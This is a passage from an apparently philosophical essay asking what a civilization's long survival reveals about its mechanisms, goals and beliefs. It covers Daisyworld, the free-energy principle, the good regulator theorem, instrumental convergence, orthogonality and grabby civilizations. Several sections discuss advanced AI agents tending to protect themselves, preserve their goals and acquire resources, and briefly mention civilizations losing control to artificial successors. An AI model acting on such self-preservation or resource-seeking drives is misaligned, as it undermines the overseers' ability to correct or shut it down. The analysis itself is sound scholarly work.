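According to Arthur, changes accumulate only if a system's features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and the variation is slow enough that the system does not lose its gains as fast as it makes them. Pando meets all three conditions. New stems come up only 30 to 40 metres from existing ones, in a grove of about 40 hectares. A stem in good soil lives longer, and the stems that sprout near it are likely to be in good soil too, so the grove gradually becomes denser where the soil is good. If new stems could appear anywhere, they would reach good soil only by luck, and the grove would not become steadily denser there. Bouchard likewise attributes adaptation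 in such plants to slow change among their parts, since they have no offspring in the usual sense.

Accumulation matters because luck alone is very unlikely to produce anything complex. Arthur takes an example from Richard Dawkins, a lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10^25 years on average to hit a given phrase, but only about ten minutes if they could keep each correct letter. Without keeping letters, a billion random tries can be expected to find a sequence of only six letters, and a billion people making a billion tries each, only twelve. So although millions of civilizations can survive ten dangerous centuries by luck, luck is unlikely to give any of them an elaborate set of safeguards that all work together. If we found such a set, we could infer that something had built it up step by step, but not that anyone had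 planned it.

### Sequential selection

Selection by survival needs many things, most of which perish, whereas in sequential selection a single system goes through many states until it reaches one that lasts. The British cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby built a machine that did this in the late 1940s. In *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*, Lenton, Daines and colleagues describe his homeostat, which consisted of four bomb navigation devices from the Second World War. Whenever one of its four main variables left a range Ashby had chosen, the machine kept rewiring itself at random until it reached a stable arrangement. It then stopped changing, though it had no preference for stability.

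Lenton and colleagues apply the same idea to life on Earth. When a new form of life evolves, it changes its environment. If the change is for the better, life flourishes until some side effect limits its growth, and the system may then settle down. If the change is for the worse, life may nearly die out, as it might in a "snowball Earth" episode, when ice covers almost the whole planet. The survivors then start again and affect the environment in new ways. The process stops, at least for a while, at the first arrangement that is stable enough. Lenton and colleagues stress that the process cannot refine that arrangement afterwards.

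Arthur and Nicholson (2023), in *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, reduce both processes to dice games in which the number on a die is the number of turns its present state will last. For selection by survival, a player rolls a great many ten-sided dice once and removes each die when its time is up. The average on the remaining dice climbs from 5.5 towards 10, although no die has changed. For sequential selection, the player has a single die, waits as many turns as it shows, and rolls again. A ten stays on the table ten times as long as a one, so someone who looks at a random moment will see, on average,

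(1² + 2² + … + 10²)/(1 + 2 + … + 10) = 7,

rather than 5.5. But this average does not increase with time. An old system is no more stable than a young one. We are just more likely to catch either of them in one of its long quiet periods.

The result changes if something carries over from one roll to the next. In another version of the game, the die starts with one face and gains a face every time it lands on its highest number. The average then grows slowly but without limit, reaching about 12 after a thousand turns and about 120 after a million. Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, makes the same point about resets in general. There is a tendency towards greater stability if some memory of earlier states survives the resets, but not if they erase every trace. Species that live through a catastrophe provide this memory in the biosphere, and a library might provide it in a civilization.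 A civilization that had nearly destroyed itself five times, and rebuilt itself differently each time, could thus reach a lasting arrangement that nobody had designed to last.

### The biosphere

Life on Earth is the hardest actual case, because it is very old and looks as if it regulates itself. The Sun has become about 30 per cent brighter since Earth formed, yet the planet has stayed habitable for some four billion years. The Gaia hypothesis, which the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis put forward in 1974, attributes this partly to life. In a passage quoted in Meynell and Lopez's *Gaia*, Lovelock and Margulis describe life as "an active adaptive control system" that keeps the Earth in homeostasis, or roughly constant conditions. Hardly anyone disputes that life affects the climate, but there is disagreement over whether it regulates the climate for its own benefit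 or has merely had helpful side effects.

Dawkins objected in 1982 that only natural selection could have produced such a control system, and that this would require a population of rival planets, most of them dead, with the successful ones spreading copies of their life to new planets. Meynell and Lopez point out that he also doubted whether selection within one planet could produce one, since organisms that used their own resources to improve the world for everyone would lose out to others that benefited without contributing.

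Andrew Watson and Lovelock replied in 1983 with Daisyworld, a mathematical model of an imaginary planet under a brightening sun. Only black and white daisies grow there. Black daisies reflect 25 per cent of the sunlight, white ones 75 per cent and bare ground 50 per cent, so a black patch is about ten degrees warmer than a white one. Both kinds grow best at 22.5°C and cannot grow below 5°C or above 40°C. At a local temperature of T degrees, each patch of daisies spreads at a rate of

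(fraction of bare ground) × (1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T)²),

and dies off at a constant rate of 0.3.

When both populations are steady, each kind spreads as fast as it dies. They have the same death rate and compete for the same bare ground, so their temperature-dependent growth rates must be equal. Their temperatures must therefore be equally far from 22.5°C, with the white patches at about 17.5°C and the black ones at about 27.5°C. These temperatures do not depend on the sun's brightness. When the sun brightens, white daisies gain ground from black ones and the planet reflects more light. With these figures, sunlight can increase by more than 80 per cent while the average temperature falls from about 26°C to about 19°C. Without daisies, the same increase would warm the planet from about 5°C to about 51°C.

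So the daisies keep their planet's temperature within a narrow range, although no daisy senses it or sacrifices anything for the others. That range isn't necessarily the best one for them. Arthur notes that if we remove the white daisies under a hot sun, the black ones warm the planet past the temperature that suits them, until the heat limits their growth and the temperature stabilizes again.

Daisyworld proves that regulation without a goal is possible, but it is a poor guide to how likely such regulation is, because the trait that benefits a daisy locally also benefits the planet. Lenton and colleagues call it a special case for this reason, and Doolittle has complained that the regulation is "baked in". *The Flask model* (Williams and Lenton, 2007) does not build in this match. It simulates microbes in a flask with a fixed supply of nutrients. The microbes start out identical, but their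 genes can mutate. These genes determine which nutrients the microbes take in, which they release, and how they affect and respond to other conditions in the flask. The effects on those other conditions are by-products of feeding, so nothing guarantees that they will benefit any of the microbes.

Recycling emerges anyway, because one microbe's waste is potential food for another. Mutants that can eat it spread, and eventually some community uses everything it releases. But the model also produces what Williams and Lenton call "rebel" organisms, mutants that multiply by exploiting an unused nutrient even though their by-products ruin conditions for the rest. The community may then collapse. Lenton and colleagues compare this to humans discovering fossil fuels.

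Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025) found something similar on a larger scale in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*. They simulated two competing ways of recycling a nutrient. The first gives off a by-product that can tip the climate and suppress a species the second depends on. In some runs the first drove out the second, and the total amount of the nutrient then declined. They concede that natural selection will often favour local traits that end up destabilizing the climate.

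Doolittle, an early critic of Gaia, now thinks that selection by survival can answer Dawkins. In *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025), he still accepts that Gaia does not reproduce, but argues that the hypothesis would make sense if biologists extended natural selection to cover differences in persistence. He finds the rival populations on Earth. All present life descends from one ancestor, and it has outlasted the descendants of that ancestor's contemporaries.

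Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept that survival alone can count as natural selection where there is a population. But they object that our biosphere's early rivals must have vanished, leaving only one biosphere, long before most of the features that Gaia is supposed to explain had evolved. Natural selection, they argue, is a form of sorting, like a school's entrance exam in music, an example they take from Sober. The exam explains why a class is full of musical children but not how any of them became musical. A single biosphere that grows more stable is like a child who becomes musical through training, so sorting does not explain the change.

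Although Arthur and Wilkinson believe in Gaia, they also reject this part of Doolittle's programme. They think he would have to stretch Darwin's theory beyond recognition, and needlessly, because an explanation by persistence can be right whether or not anyone calls it Darwinian. The name matters even less for an unknown intelligence, which could have become safe, or been one of the few that were always safe, without wanting to be.

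Hermida and Okasha raise a more serious difficulty. With only one case, we cannot distinguish selection from luck. If a coin that we know is slightly biased lands heads on a single toss, we cannot tell whether the bias or chance was responsible. Similarly, a lineage may acquire a trait that improves its chances and then survive for some other reason. This seems right if we know only that the lineage survived, but with more detailed evidence, one case can be enough. An investigator can establish that a sprinkler put out a fire even if no other building has one. If a civilization's history showed that a certain safeguard had stopped three accidental launches, we would know that the safeguard had saved it.

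### The free-energy principle

Selection by survival and sequential selection both explain how something could last without having goals. But some theorists have argued that anything that lasts must behave as if it had something like a mind. The best-known such argument is the free-energy principle, which the British neuroscientist Karl Friston first developed for the brain. In *Life as We Know It* (2013), he extended it to anything that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings.

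The principle applies to systems that meet certain conditions. Their states must change according to fixed laws plus some random noise. In the long run they must settle into a steady pattern, in which each state has a definite probability. They must also have a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states that separates inside from outside in a statistical sense. Once we know the state of the boundary, the inside can tell us nothing more about the outside. If b is the state of the boundary, μ the state of the inside and η the state of the outside, this means that

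p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

In a living cell, the membrane would be the boundary. Some boundary states are sensory, meaning the outside affects them, and others are active, meaning they affect the outside.

Inside and outside are each correlated with the boundary, and so in general with each other. Friston therefore pairs each internal state with a probability distribution q over the states of the outside, as though the internal state were a guess about what is out there. He then defines the free energy, a statistical quantity rather than a physical one, as

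F = −ln p(b) + D(q, p(η | b)).

The first term is large when the boundary is in an improbable state. D measures how far the guess q is from the correct distribution given the boundary, and it is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. A system that keeps returning to its usual states will, on average, move towards probable ones, and Friston argues that we can describe this movement as reducing F. Reducing F also brings q closer to the correct distribution, which is what a statistician does when inferring hidden causes from data. So we can describe anything that meets the conditions as inferring the causes of its sensory states and acting to make its expectations come true.

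In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai found that different papers define the Markov blanket in ways that are not equivalent, and that crucial steps in the derivation need unstated assumptions. They also gave counterexamples to the original form of the central result, and showed that where the result does hold, q simply equals the correct distribution. They concluded that the case for describing this as inference was not strong enough, but did not rule out that the general idea could be made to work.

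A physical boundary might not be a statistical one. Two people on opposite sides of a door both hear a knock. A minute later they both remember it, so their memories are correlated, but the door no longer holds any trace of the knock. Knowing the door's present state therefore does not make the two sides independent, even though everything that passed between them went through the door.

Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021). They treated the critique as aimed at an early version of the principle, and discussed which kinds of circulating flow a system can have without losing its blanket. They also distinguished exact inference, in which q equals the correct distribution, from approximate inference, in which q is only close to it.

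In *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?* (2022), Miguel Aguilera and colleagues then tested the principle on linear systems with weak connections between their parts, which are about the simplest systems to which it could apply. The conditions held only for a narrow range of these, in which the system and its surroundings influenced each other symmetrically. Such symmetry is very unusual in living things. They also found a gap in the step that links behaviour to inference, which treats the movement of the average state as if it were the average movement of the states. The two can differ because what a system does next depends on its history, and the average over all possible histories leaves that out.

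Conor Heins and Da Costa, who work with Friston, agreed that a physical boundary does not guarantee a Markov blanket, and worked out when it does for one broad class of systems. Friston and his colleagues have since restated the principle in terms of whole histories, in *Path Integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things* (2023). This deals with the problem of the door, because someone who knew the door's entire history would know about the knock. They also distinguish several kinds of system, and suggest that only those that can be described as inferring their own actions may be candidates for sentience. This makes the theory more plausible, but it also means that persistence is not enough, because we would have to know which kind of system we had found.

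In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues accept the mathematics for the sake of argument but question whether it describes real agents. They point out that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets to help statisticians identify which variables in a model they can safely ignore. The position of a blanket therefore depends on which variables the statistician has included. Friston's followers treat it as a real boundary around an agent, and nothing in the mathematics justifies that. A scientist can use a model to make inferences about a cell without the cell itself having a model or making inferences.

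Maxwell Ramstead, another of Friston's collaborators, replied that scientific models are instruments, so using the theory does not require claiming that the cell literally contains a model. In a later paper with Friston and others, *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2023), he argues that the theory is a map of things that behave as if they were maps. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a way of modelling things, but it concedes that a thing can fit the theory without containing a model. Physicists can make excellent predictions by describing a ray of light as taking the quickest route between two points, but the light has not compared any routes. Similarly, even if we can describe every lasting thing as inferring the causes of its inputs, it does not follow that every lasting thing has beliefs or goals. And if the description fits every lasting thing, whether or not it has a mind, then finding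 that it fits an unknown intelligence has a likelihood ratio of one and is no evidence that the intelligence has a mind.

### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ashby, the builder of the homeostat, published a similar result earlier, in 1970, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title's claim is true and lasting requires good regulation, then anything that has lasted must contain a model of whatever threatens it.

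The theorem concerns a system in some state s, a regulator that responds with an action r, and an outcome that depends on both. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, making the outcome as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest good regulator always responds to the same state with the same action, so r is a function of s, and they mean only this by a model.

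Suppose that the system's state s can be −1, 0 or 1, and that the outcome is s + r, where r is the regulator's action. The regulator can hold the outcome at zero by always choosing r = −s. Its actions then mirror the system's states, and it seems fair to say that they model the system. If the outcome is s × r instead, the regulator can hold it at zero by always choosing r = 0. This is also a function of s, so it also counts as a model, although it contains no information about s.

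The definition of a good regulator is just as undemanding, since it requires only that the outcome be predictable. A heating system that keeps a house at exactly −50°C satisfies it perfectly. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can respond to the exact state of the system, so the regulator never has to work out what that state is. The daisies of Daisyworld are not optimal regulators, since the temperature drifts by several degrees. But they do model their sun in the theorem's sense, because each level of sunlight within the range where both kinds grow corresponds to a definite proportion of white daisies.

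John Wentworth proved a more substantial version in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His regulator has only partial information about the system, and must select what to store before it receives one of many possible tasks. To perform as well as possible on all of them, it has to retain everything that the information implies about the probable state of the system. This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "model", and it is relevant to whether survivors must hold true beliefs. But the result applies only to a regulator that has had to prepare for a wide variety of tasks and has done so optimally. A civilization could have lasted a million years by doing one thing adequately, and some things, such as boulders, last without regulating anything.

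## What survival says about an agent's goals

If the unknown intelligence is an agent, meaning that it chooses what to do based on what it wants, its long survival has four possible explanations. It may value survival for its own sake, or as a means to its other goals. Its habits may happen to keep it alive, just as the daisies in the Daisyworld model happen to keep their planet cool. Finally, others may keep it alive.

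Four people might all live to ninety-five for different reasons. The first is terrified of dying and sees a doctor every week. The second looks after her health because she wants to finish a dictionary she began at thirty. The third has always liked long walks and plain food and never thinks about his health. The fourth has a niece who cooks his meals and counts out his pills. We can't tell from their ages which is which, but we might find out if their circumstances changed. The second might stop taking her medicine once her dictionary was published, and the fourth might die within months if his niece moved away.

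The same is true of a civilization, though a very long record of survival might support some explanations more than others. Deliberate caution probably has some advantage over lucky habits when the dangers keep changing, since a habit that protects against one danger may be useless against the next. But a powerful guardian could protect a civilization better than either.

### Why most goals favour survival

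The second explanation seems to apply to almost any agent. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, unless someone deliberately counteracts these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals will often share instrumental goals, because a few things are useful for achieving nearly any goal. Both were writing about AI, but the argument requires only that an agent has goals and can reason about how to achieve them, so it applies equally to an evolved intelligence.

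Bostrom's argument about survival is short. If an agent has a goal that extends into the future, and is still around in the future, it will often be able to do something to help achieve it. So it has a reason now to make sure that it will be around. Suppose the agent would achieve its goal with probability p if it survived and q if it did not, and that achieving the goal is worth V to it. Protecting itself is then worthwhile as long as the cost is less than

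(p − q)V.

This formula doesn't include the content of the goal, so the argument covers many goals. But the reason to survive disappears if q is as high as p, because someone else would do the job just as well. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one may decide to destroy itself and leave the universe to the stronger. Bostrom likewise thinks software agents that can copy themselves may not care about any particular copy. Keeping their goals would matter more to them than keeping their bodies.

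The case for acquiring resources is similar. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything it wanted, including backups and defences. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the resources of other stars to defend it. Bostrom also imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If it had nothing more useful to do, it might keep recounting them, using more and more resources to rule out smaller and smaller chances of a mistake. Impatience would not necessarily stop an agent from expanding either. An agent that heavily discounts the future places almost no value today on a spacecraft it will launch in a hundred million years, but it discounts the resources the launch will use by the same factor.

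Still, this part of the argument depends much more on circumstances. Bostrom concedes that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't travel through space easily, and that a latecomer may find everything taken. He adds that uncertainty about whether it has powerful rivals complicates an agent's reasons in ways we do not fully understand. An old civilization could therefore have had good reason to stay alive without having good reason to expand beyond its home.

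### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that an intelligence could be old and clever enough to avoid destroying itself and still not want good things. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A brilliant planner could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculating the decimals of pi.

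The orthogonality thesis resembles David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, as Armstrong notes in *Arguing orthogonality, published form*. But Bostrom's argument does not require Hume to be right. Even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony on Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Monday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man may still plan with great intelligence.

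Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Long survival adds another exception, since an agent that wanted above all to stop existing would presumably have done so, unless someone prevented it.

The thesis concerns which goals are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom would not be surprised if evolved aliens cared about food, injury and their offspring, and if those from a social species felt loyalty to their group and resented free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. We do not know whether the unknown intelligence evolved or was built, so we cannot rule out the sand-counter, but we need not think it as likely as an alien that cares about its offspring.

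### From survival back to goals

Instrumental convergence lets us predict that an agent will try to survive even if we do not know its final goal. For the same reason, we can learn very little about that goal from the agent's survival.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an explorer on a distant planet who finds a huge structure of metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. She can be confident that someone built it for a purpose, because efficient ways of moving matter and energy would help with a great many purposes. For the same reason, she cannot tell whether the builders were making cars or computers.

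Suppose an agent could have any of a thousand final goals, all equally likely at first, and that 950 of them give it reason to stay in existence while 50 would lead it to end itself. If we learn that the agent is very old, we can rule out the 50, and the probability of each remaining goal rises from 0.1 per cent to about 0.105 per cent. Identifying one goal among a thousand takes about ten yes-or-no questions, and learning the agent's age gives us only as much information as 0.07 of one question. If 999 of the goals had favoured survival, we would have learned even less. So the more widely instrumental convergence holds, the weaker survival is as evidence about final goals.

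Two agents with opposite values could have identical survival records. One might be a gardener that wants the Galaxy to contain as much life as possible, and the other a sterilizer that wants it to contain no life but itself. Each repairs its machines, keeps backups on several moons, watches for asteroids and prevents its factions from destroying its equipment. Until one of them can reach another star, even a million years of this would be no evidence for the gardener over the sterilizer. The difference would become clear only when they arrived at a planet with life.

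We also cannot infer that a survivor values survival. Yudkowsky compares this to reasoning that everyone on an aeroplane must enjoy buying tickets, since nobody gets on board without one. The passengers bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere. He also points out that a chess program that has protected its pawns for thirty moves will still sacrifice one as soon as that is the best way to win, so an observer would be wrong to conclude that it never would. In the same way, the gardener might look after itself for a million years and then burn up its last reserves to seed a thousand planets.

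### Lane's two goals

William Lane tries to infer much more from instrumental convergence. In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis* (2025), he argues that scholars should take seriously the possibility that an alien civilization is active on Earth. He bases his account of how it would behave on what he calls the dual-goals hypothesis, which he also defends in *Self-Preservation and Information*. He argues that an advanced civilization would seek to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever its ultimate goals. It would therefore gather information about other inhabited planets, hide while doing so, and remove any civilization that threatened to become dangerous.

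Lane first assumes that a civilization acts as a single agent towards outsiders, however divided it is at home. He explains that there would otherwise be too many possibilities for a meaningful theory. That makes the assumption convenient, but it isn't evidence that it's true. Cooper imagined two competing beacons from one planetary system, which would be a counterexample.

Lane accepts that we can know nothing of a civilization's ultimate goals. In the companion paper, he argues that these are unlikely to affect us unless they expressly concern less advanced civilizations, so he treats self-preservation and resources as the only goals in his analysis. This is the weakest step in his argument. The gardener and the sterilizer both have goals that concern other life, as would a missionary or a zoologist. An instrumental goal also matters only insofar as it serves an ultimate one, so without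 knowing the ultimate goal, we cannot say how much risk a civilization would take for more information, or how much information it would give up for safety.

Lane then argues that information is the resource worth seeking elsewhere, because goods would take more effort to bring from another star than to make at home, while information takes little effort to send. This seems right about trade in goods. But Bostrom, starting from the same two goals, expects a superintelligent agent without rivals to spread in all directions and use matter where it finds it. Lane thinks that an advanced civilization would have a stable population and need little matter, and that colonies could give away its position. Both would be acquiring resources, but Bostrom's agent would fill the Galaxy, while Lane's civilization would stay at home and secretly gather information about others.

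Bostrom notes that in the usual formal models, information never has negative value, but it has no value if it would not change any decision. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. A civilization with a settled and successful way of life might likewise gain little from new information. Lane replies in effect that curiosity is nearly universal, and that it helps complex systems survive even when the information has no immediate use. But seeking knowledge for its own sake is a final goal, and Lane had said that we can know nothing about an agent's final goals.

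Lane's last step, from self-preservation to removing threats, relies on the fear that another civilization might strike first. By "termination" he means whatever is enough to remove the danger, which might or might not be extinction. But a civilization could also survive by hiding, moving away or spreading out. Yudkowsky uses another plane ticket to warn against this kind of shortcut. Paying him $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco would get you there, but so would paying someone else $400. A strategy has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. Lane concedes that civilizations that arise late might do better to conceal themselves, since an attack could reveal them to someone more advanced. He also holds that no civilization can ever be sure it has no equal or superior within range. If so, every civilization has some reason not to attack.

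Self-copying probes travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light could get from the centre of the Galaxy to its edge in about five million years, and the typical potentially habitable planet is about two billion years older than Earth. A civilization interested only in safety could therefore have sterilized Earth long ago. Lane infers that any civilization watching us has put off destroying us because we are a continuing source of information. Our existence is evidence against ancient civilizations nearby that thoroughly exterminate others. But it is at least as probable if the Galaxy is otherwise empty, so it does not favour the view that someone is watching us over the view that nobody is there.

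### Objections to convergence

Some philosophers doubt that most goals favour survival. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because trying would take time and probably fail. If an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would just delay the milk.

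He then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires. He gives each complete way the world could go a random number for how much the agent likes it. The numbers are independent and all have the same expected value. Given any two options, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. So if its only options are to survive or be destroyed, it has an even chance of choosing survival.

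Gallow finds that an agent with three or more options is biased towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can end itself, with one certain outcome, or carry on in either of two ways, each with two equally likely outcomes. The value of an uncertain option is the average of its outcomes' values, and averages tend to be less extreme than single values, so the certain option is more often the best (and more often the worst). If the outcomes' values are drawn at random from the same bell curve, the agent ends itself about 37 per cent of the time and chooses each of the other options about 32 per cent of the time. Ending itself is the most likely single choice, although the agent carries on 63 per cent of the time.

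Gallow also finds a bias towards options that lead to more choices later. If an agent can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, it will wait nine times out of ten, because today's prize is only one of ten that it might like best. This bias does not always favour survival, even though an agent that no longer exists cannot collect a prize. In Gallow's counterexample, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it is still alive. The bias then favours pulling the trigger, although an agent that did so ten times would have only a 16 per cent chance of surviving. Of the items on Bostrom's list, Gallow confirms only a tendency for agents to preserve their desires, and even that depends on the decision they face.

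The mathematics is sound, but random desires of this kind are very strange. An agent might love a world with a million diamonds and hate one with a million and one. Someone who simply wants diamonds likes both, and can use anything that helps produce more. Yudkowsky therefore restricts his version of the claim to goals that a short computer program could express, and calls a strategy convergent if it seems to help achieve at least 90 per cent of them. He estimates the percentage by intuition and has not done the count, so the disagreement is partly about which goals to include and partly about what the count would show.

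The objection matters less for an agent that we already know has survived. Suppose Gallow is right and only half of all agents protect themselves. If the risks are the same as in the example of three kinds of civilization, 1 per cent per century for agents that protect themselves and 20 per cent for the rest, then 89 per cent of the agents that last ten centuries protect themselves, and so do practically all of those that last fifty. His result changes our starting estimate, but a long enough record of survival outweighs it. We would still not know why these agents protect themselves.

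The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises a different difficulty, about what it means to promote a goal. One family of theories explains promotion in terms of probability, and another in terms of fit. He argues that accepting either undermines the more alarming conclusions that people draw from instrumental convergence.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute only the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. They distinguish taking suitable means to one's ends from having good reasons for those ends, and point out that instrumental convergence concerns only the first. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has.

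In an example from the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day and does not press it. She works on the goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second, so she never seems to neglect a goal she has. A critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and is giving up something she needs to get one.

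Another participant traced the dispute to how an agent judges the future. If Marian judges tomorrow by what she wants today, an unfinished wall is a reason to press the button. If she judges each day by what she will want on that day, it is not. But an agent that judges the second way would want to switch at once to very easy goals. Southan answered that the paper claims only that instrumental rationality does not forbid agents from abandoning their goals. It does not predict that they will, and there may be other reasons to expect them to keep their goals.

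The critic seems to be right about anyone who wants a particular result, such as a blue wall, rather than just wanting to act on whatever goal they have at the time. The timing argument also seems to prove too much. An agent that lets itself be destroyed has no goals left to neglect, so by the same reasoning the woman with the dictionary could stop taking her medicine halfway through the letter S without failing her dictionary in any way.

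An agent's goals can still change for ordinary reasons. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trust it, or drop part of a complicated goal that takes a lot of memory to store and rarely matters. So the goals that helped a civilization survive its most dangerous century may not be the ones it has a million years later.

### Which values selection would favour

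Even if survival eliminates few goals, competition might eliminate more. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Buhler (2023) argues that some values suit space colonization better than others. An agent that values spreading for its own sake will probably spread further than one that worries about polluting space. The civilizations that control the most resources should therefore tend to have the values that best help them "grab" resources.

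Buhler distinguishes selection within a civilization from selection between civilizations. For the first, he draws on *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), in which the economist Robin Hanson modelled a wave of colonists spreading from star to star. Each colony launches N "seeds", of which only one in A survives the journey, so it founds N/A new colonies on average. If N/A were greater than one at the front of the wave, some colonists could set off a little earlier or fly a little further and still increase in number while pulling ahead to become the new front. This process stops only when the front is moving as fast as it can with each colony founding just one more on average. The colonists at the front eventually behave as if staying there were all that mattered, whatever the first colonists wanted.

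The model makes some specific predictions. For example, a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far through the hazards of space are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. But it does not predict whether the colonists are kind to one another, except where kindness would slow their expansion. According to Hanson, the model requires that values vary or be able to change, that colonies be free to act on them, that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, and that the process has gone on for a long time.

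Given enough time, even a slight advantage is decisive. Suppose that one in a thousand members of a civilization has expansionist values, and that this group's resources grow by 1 per cent per century relative to everyone else's. The group would catch up with the rest after about 69,000 years, but only if groups with different values could keep competing for that long. A civilization might permanently fix its values before then, which Buhler calls early value lock-in. Its members could then spread across a galaxy without becoming more expansionist, and only selection between civilizations would remain.

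Buhler expects selection between civilizations to be much weaker than selection within them. One likely reason is that an advantage in speed does not compound. If two civilizations start expanding at the same time and one is 10 per cent faster, it will hold about a third more space, even after a million years, because volume grows as the cube of the radius. A commenter on his post adds that if travel near the speed of light is easy, mildly and fanatically expansionist civilizations will spread at almost the same speed. Another commenter thinks that even selection within civilizations is fairly weak, because it requires many different agents to compete over a long period. Buhler replies that the relevant competition on Earth, a race to settle space, has not yet begun.

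Buhler himself raises an objection based on instrumental convergence. Agents who care nothing for expansion might still expand as fast as they can to avoid falling behind, and pursue what they really want afterwards. He cites Carl Shulman's argument that agents who want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives would be nearly as expansionist as "locusts" that want only to spread. Selection can therefore favour expansionist final goals only to the extent that convergence fails. Where convergence holds, many different goals again lead to the same kind of behaviour.

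Self-destruction might also eliminate some values before the race for space begins. Will Aldred, another commenter, lists natural selection, cultural evolution, self-destruction and expansion as successive influences on a civilization's values. The argument from survival leads to almost the opposite conclusion to Buhler's. Sagan and Newman applied it to colonization in a 1983 passage that Hanson quotes, and expected the societies that spread furthest to be those "least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism". Both selection effects could be real. Self-destruction would remove the values that lead to it, and expansion would favour values that lead a civilization to spread, so the civilizations that remain might be very careful not to destroy themselves but still very greedy for new territory. Aldred adds that if civilizations often lose control to artificial successors, these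 may have values that none of the earlier stages selected.

Hanson and three colleagues returned to the subject in 2021 with a model of "grabby" civilizations, which expand quickly, last indefinitely, visibly transform the space they control and prevent new civilizations from arising there. They offered it to explain why humans have appeared so early in the history of a universe that may stay habitable for trillions of years. If grabby civilizations will soon occupy everything, no new civilization can appear much later. They estimated that each would control between 100,000 and ten million galaxies before others blocked its expansion, and that our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

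Critics of this scenario doubt that our early arrival supports it, because similar reasoning also counts against it. If grabby civilizations were going to fill the universe, a typical observer would belong to one, and we do not. The critics accept that any civilizations that expand quickly and last will come to occupy far more space than the others, but they deny that such civilizations must be conspicuous. Building huge structures around stars takes time and might slow expansion, and small probes could get their fuel from planets or the solar wind. A civilization might also expand out of curiosity or to get early warning of threats, neither of which requires it to transform whatever it finds.

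The critics also argue that a civilization that wants to go on expanding has to consider what happens when it meets another. If each tries to eliminate the other, at least one stops expanding, whereas both can continue if they can share the same space. A civilization that had visibly remade thousands of galaxies would look like a monopolist and might provoke an attack, so selection could favour expanders that are inconspicuous and willing to coexist. They might even let new civilizations arise in their territory. The critics admit that this is speculative, though no more so than the reasons for expecting conspicuous expanders.

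We cannot assume that a civilization has expansionist values just because it is old. It could have survived for a million years on one planet or while crossing the Galaxy, and only in the second case would it have been through the kind of race that Hanson and Buhler describe. We might have some reason to suspect expansionist values if we came across the civilization by chance. Suppose that only one civilization in a hundred expands, but that each expander occupies a thousand planetary systems while each of the others occupies one. An inhabited system picked at random would then have about a 91 per cent chance of belonging to an expander, even if the expanders were no older than the rest.

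## Whether survivors must be accurate and rational

A false belief can kill an agent whatever its goals are, so survival might be better evidence about an intelligence's beliefs than about its goals. The American philosopher W. V. Quine remarked in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969) that creatures whose inductions always fail have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind" (as quoted by Quotewise). An induction is an inference from past cases to new ones. An animal that has eaten red berries ten times and fallen ill each time, but still expects them to be safe, will probably leave few descendants.

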